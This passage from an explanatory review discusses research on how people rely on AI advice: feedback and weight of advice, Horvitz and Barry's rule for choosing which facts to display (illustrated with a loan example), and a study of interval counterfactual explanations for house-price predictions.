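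Feedback had a bigger effect on reliance than on accuracy. The researchers measured reliance as

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's prediction)

Someone who moves their estimate from 40% to 55% when the AI predicts 70% gives the AI a weight of 0.5. People who received feedback gave the AI more weight, which helped them on average because the AI was more accurate than they were.

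People who received feedback could also overreact to bad luck. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, they gave it less weight when judging the next couple, and their error on that couple tended to be larger. Even a good model will often be wrong about individual couples or borrowers, so a single failure is weak evidence against it. Showing results for groups of cases might reduce this overreaction, though Ahn and colleagues did not test that.

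In lending, the main drawback of feedback is the delay, since a borrower may take years to repay or default. A bank could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but the officers would learn only about the kinds of people the bank used to accept.

### Choosing which facts to display

If an officer can read only a few facts, the bank could choose the ones most likely to improve her decision. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes a rule for choosing them, which they developed in the 1990s for engineers at NASA's Mission Control. The engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters on screens crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages, and might have to decide very quickly whether to stop an engine.

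The rule gives each hidden fact a value:

value of revealing e = U(action after seeing E and e) − U(action after seeing E)

Here E is what the screen already displays, e is the extra fact, and U is the average payoff of an action, calculated from everything the software has recorded. A fact that would not change the action has no value.

Suppose a loan officer looks at an applicant's income and debts, puts the chance of repayment at 70% and decides to lend. Based on the full records, the chance is only 45%, so the loan would lose the bank €750 on average. If the screen also showed a recent missed payment, she would lower her estimate to 50% and decline, so revealing the missed payment is worth €750. If it instead showed the applicant's six years in the job, she would raise her estimate to 73% and still lend, so revealing it is worth nothing.

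Horvitz and Barry add two refinements. They subtract the loss caused by delay, because every extra reading takes time, and they replace the ideal expert with a model of how real users respond. If only 40% of officers would decline after seeing the missed payment, the value of revealing it is €300. For the Shuttle, instructors built such models by removing from the experts' engine model the connections that trainees tended not to know about. The researchers preferred the simpler version, which assumes expert users, for monitoring the Shuttle live, because only experts made those decisions.

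A prototype used the rule to highlight important readings in colour. The staff were enthusiastic, but the paper reports no test of whether it improved decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea in the house-price experiment, where highlighting the attributes that people had overlooked helped with one AI and hurt with the other.

The rule also depends heavily on the software being right. The software first works out the best action, then values each fact by whether it leads the person to that action. If the model is wrong about an applicant, the software will rate the one fact that would have alerted the officer as worthless or harmful and leave it off the screen. Horvitz and Barry recognised that their models could be incomplete and hoped to allow for this later. They also let users call up any hidden reading, which is a sensible safeguard, though an officer in a hurry may not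 use it.

### Ranges instead of single changes

An ordinary counterfactual gives exact attribute values that would change the prediction, such as a living area of 92 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for each attribute, such as 90 to 100 square metres. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with SHAP values and with the prediction alone. The study had 236 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, and used a set of Dutch houses with ten attributes each.

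In the first part, participants saw a house's profile and the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and estimated the true price. They did this for 20 houses and learned the true price after each one. The errors of people who saw interval counterfactuals were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller than those of people who saw only the prediction (p < 0.05). The improvements with single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and SHAP values (p = 0.16) were not significant.

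The researchers call this outcome "model understanding", but it measures decision quality, because it is based on how close people came to the true price. In a more direct test of understanding, participants guessed the AI's prediction for 20 new houses. Those who had seen ranges did no better than those who had seen no explanation, and their own price estimates were no better either. Any benefit seems to have lasted only while the prediction and its explanation were on the screen.

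In the study by Röber and colleagues, the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so their claim that the results clearly show the superiority of interval counterfactuals is too strong. One of the three comparisons with the prediction alone was statistically significant at the usual threshold, and another came close.

In the last part, participants decided for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. People who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation, but only when all ten attributes were visible. When three were hidden, all groups chose the AI in most cases. The researchers treat choosing the AI as a sign of trust.

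People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so trusting the AI more was probably a good idea with these houses. This greater trust may also explain the smaller errors in the first part, where the ranges could have helped simply by keeping people closer to the AI's price. The researchers never varied the AI's accuracy, so they could not tell whether people with interval counterfactuals would have followed a worse model just as readily.
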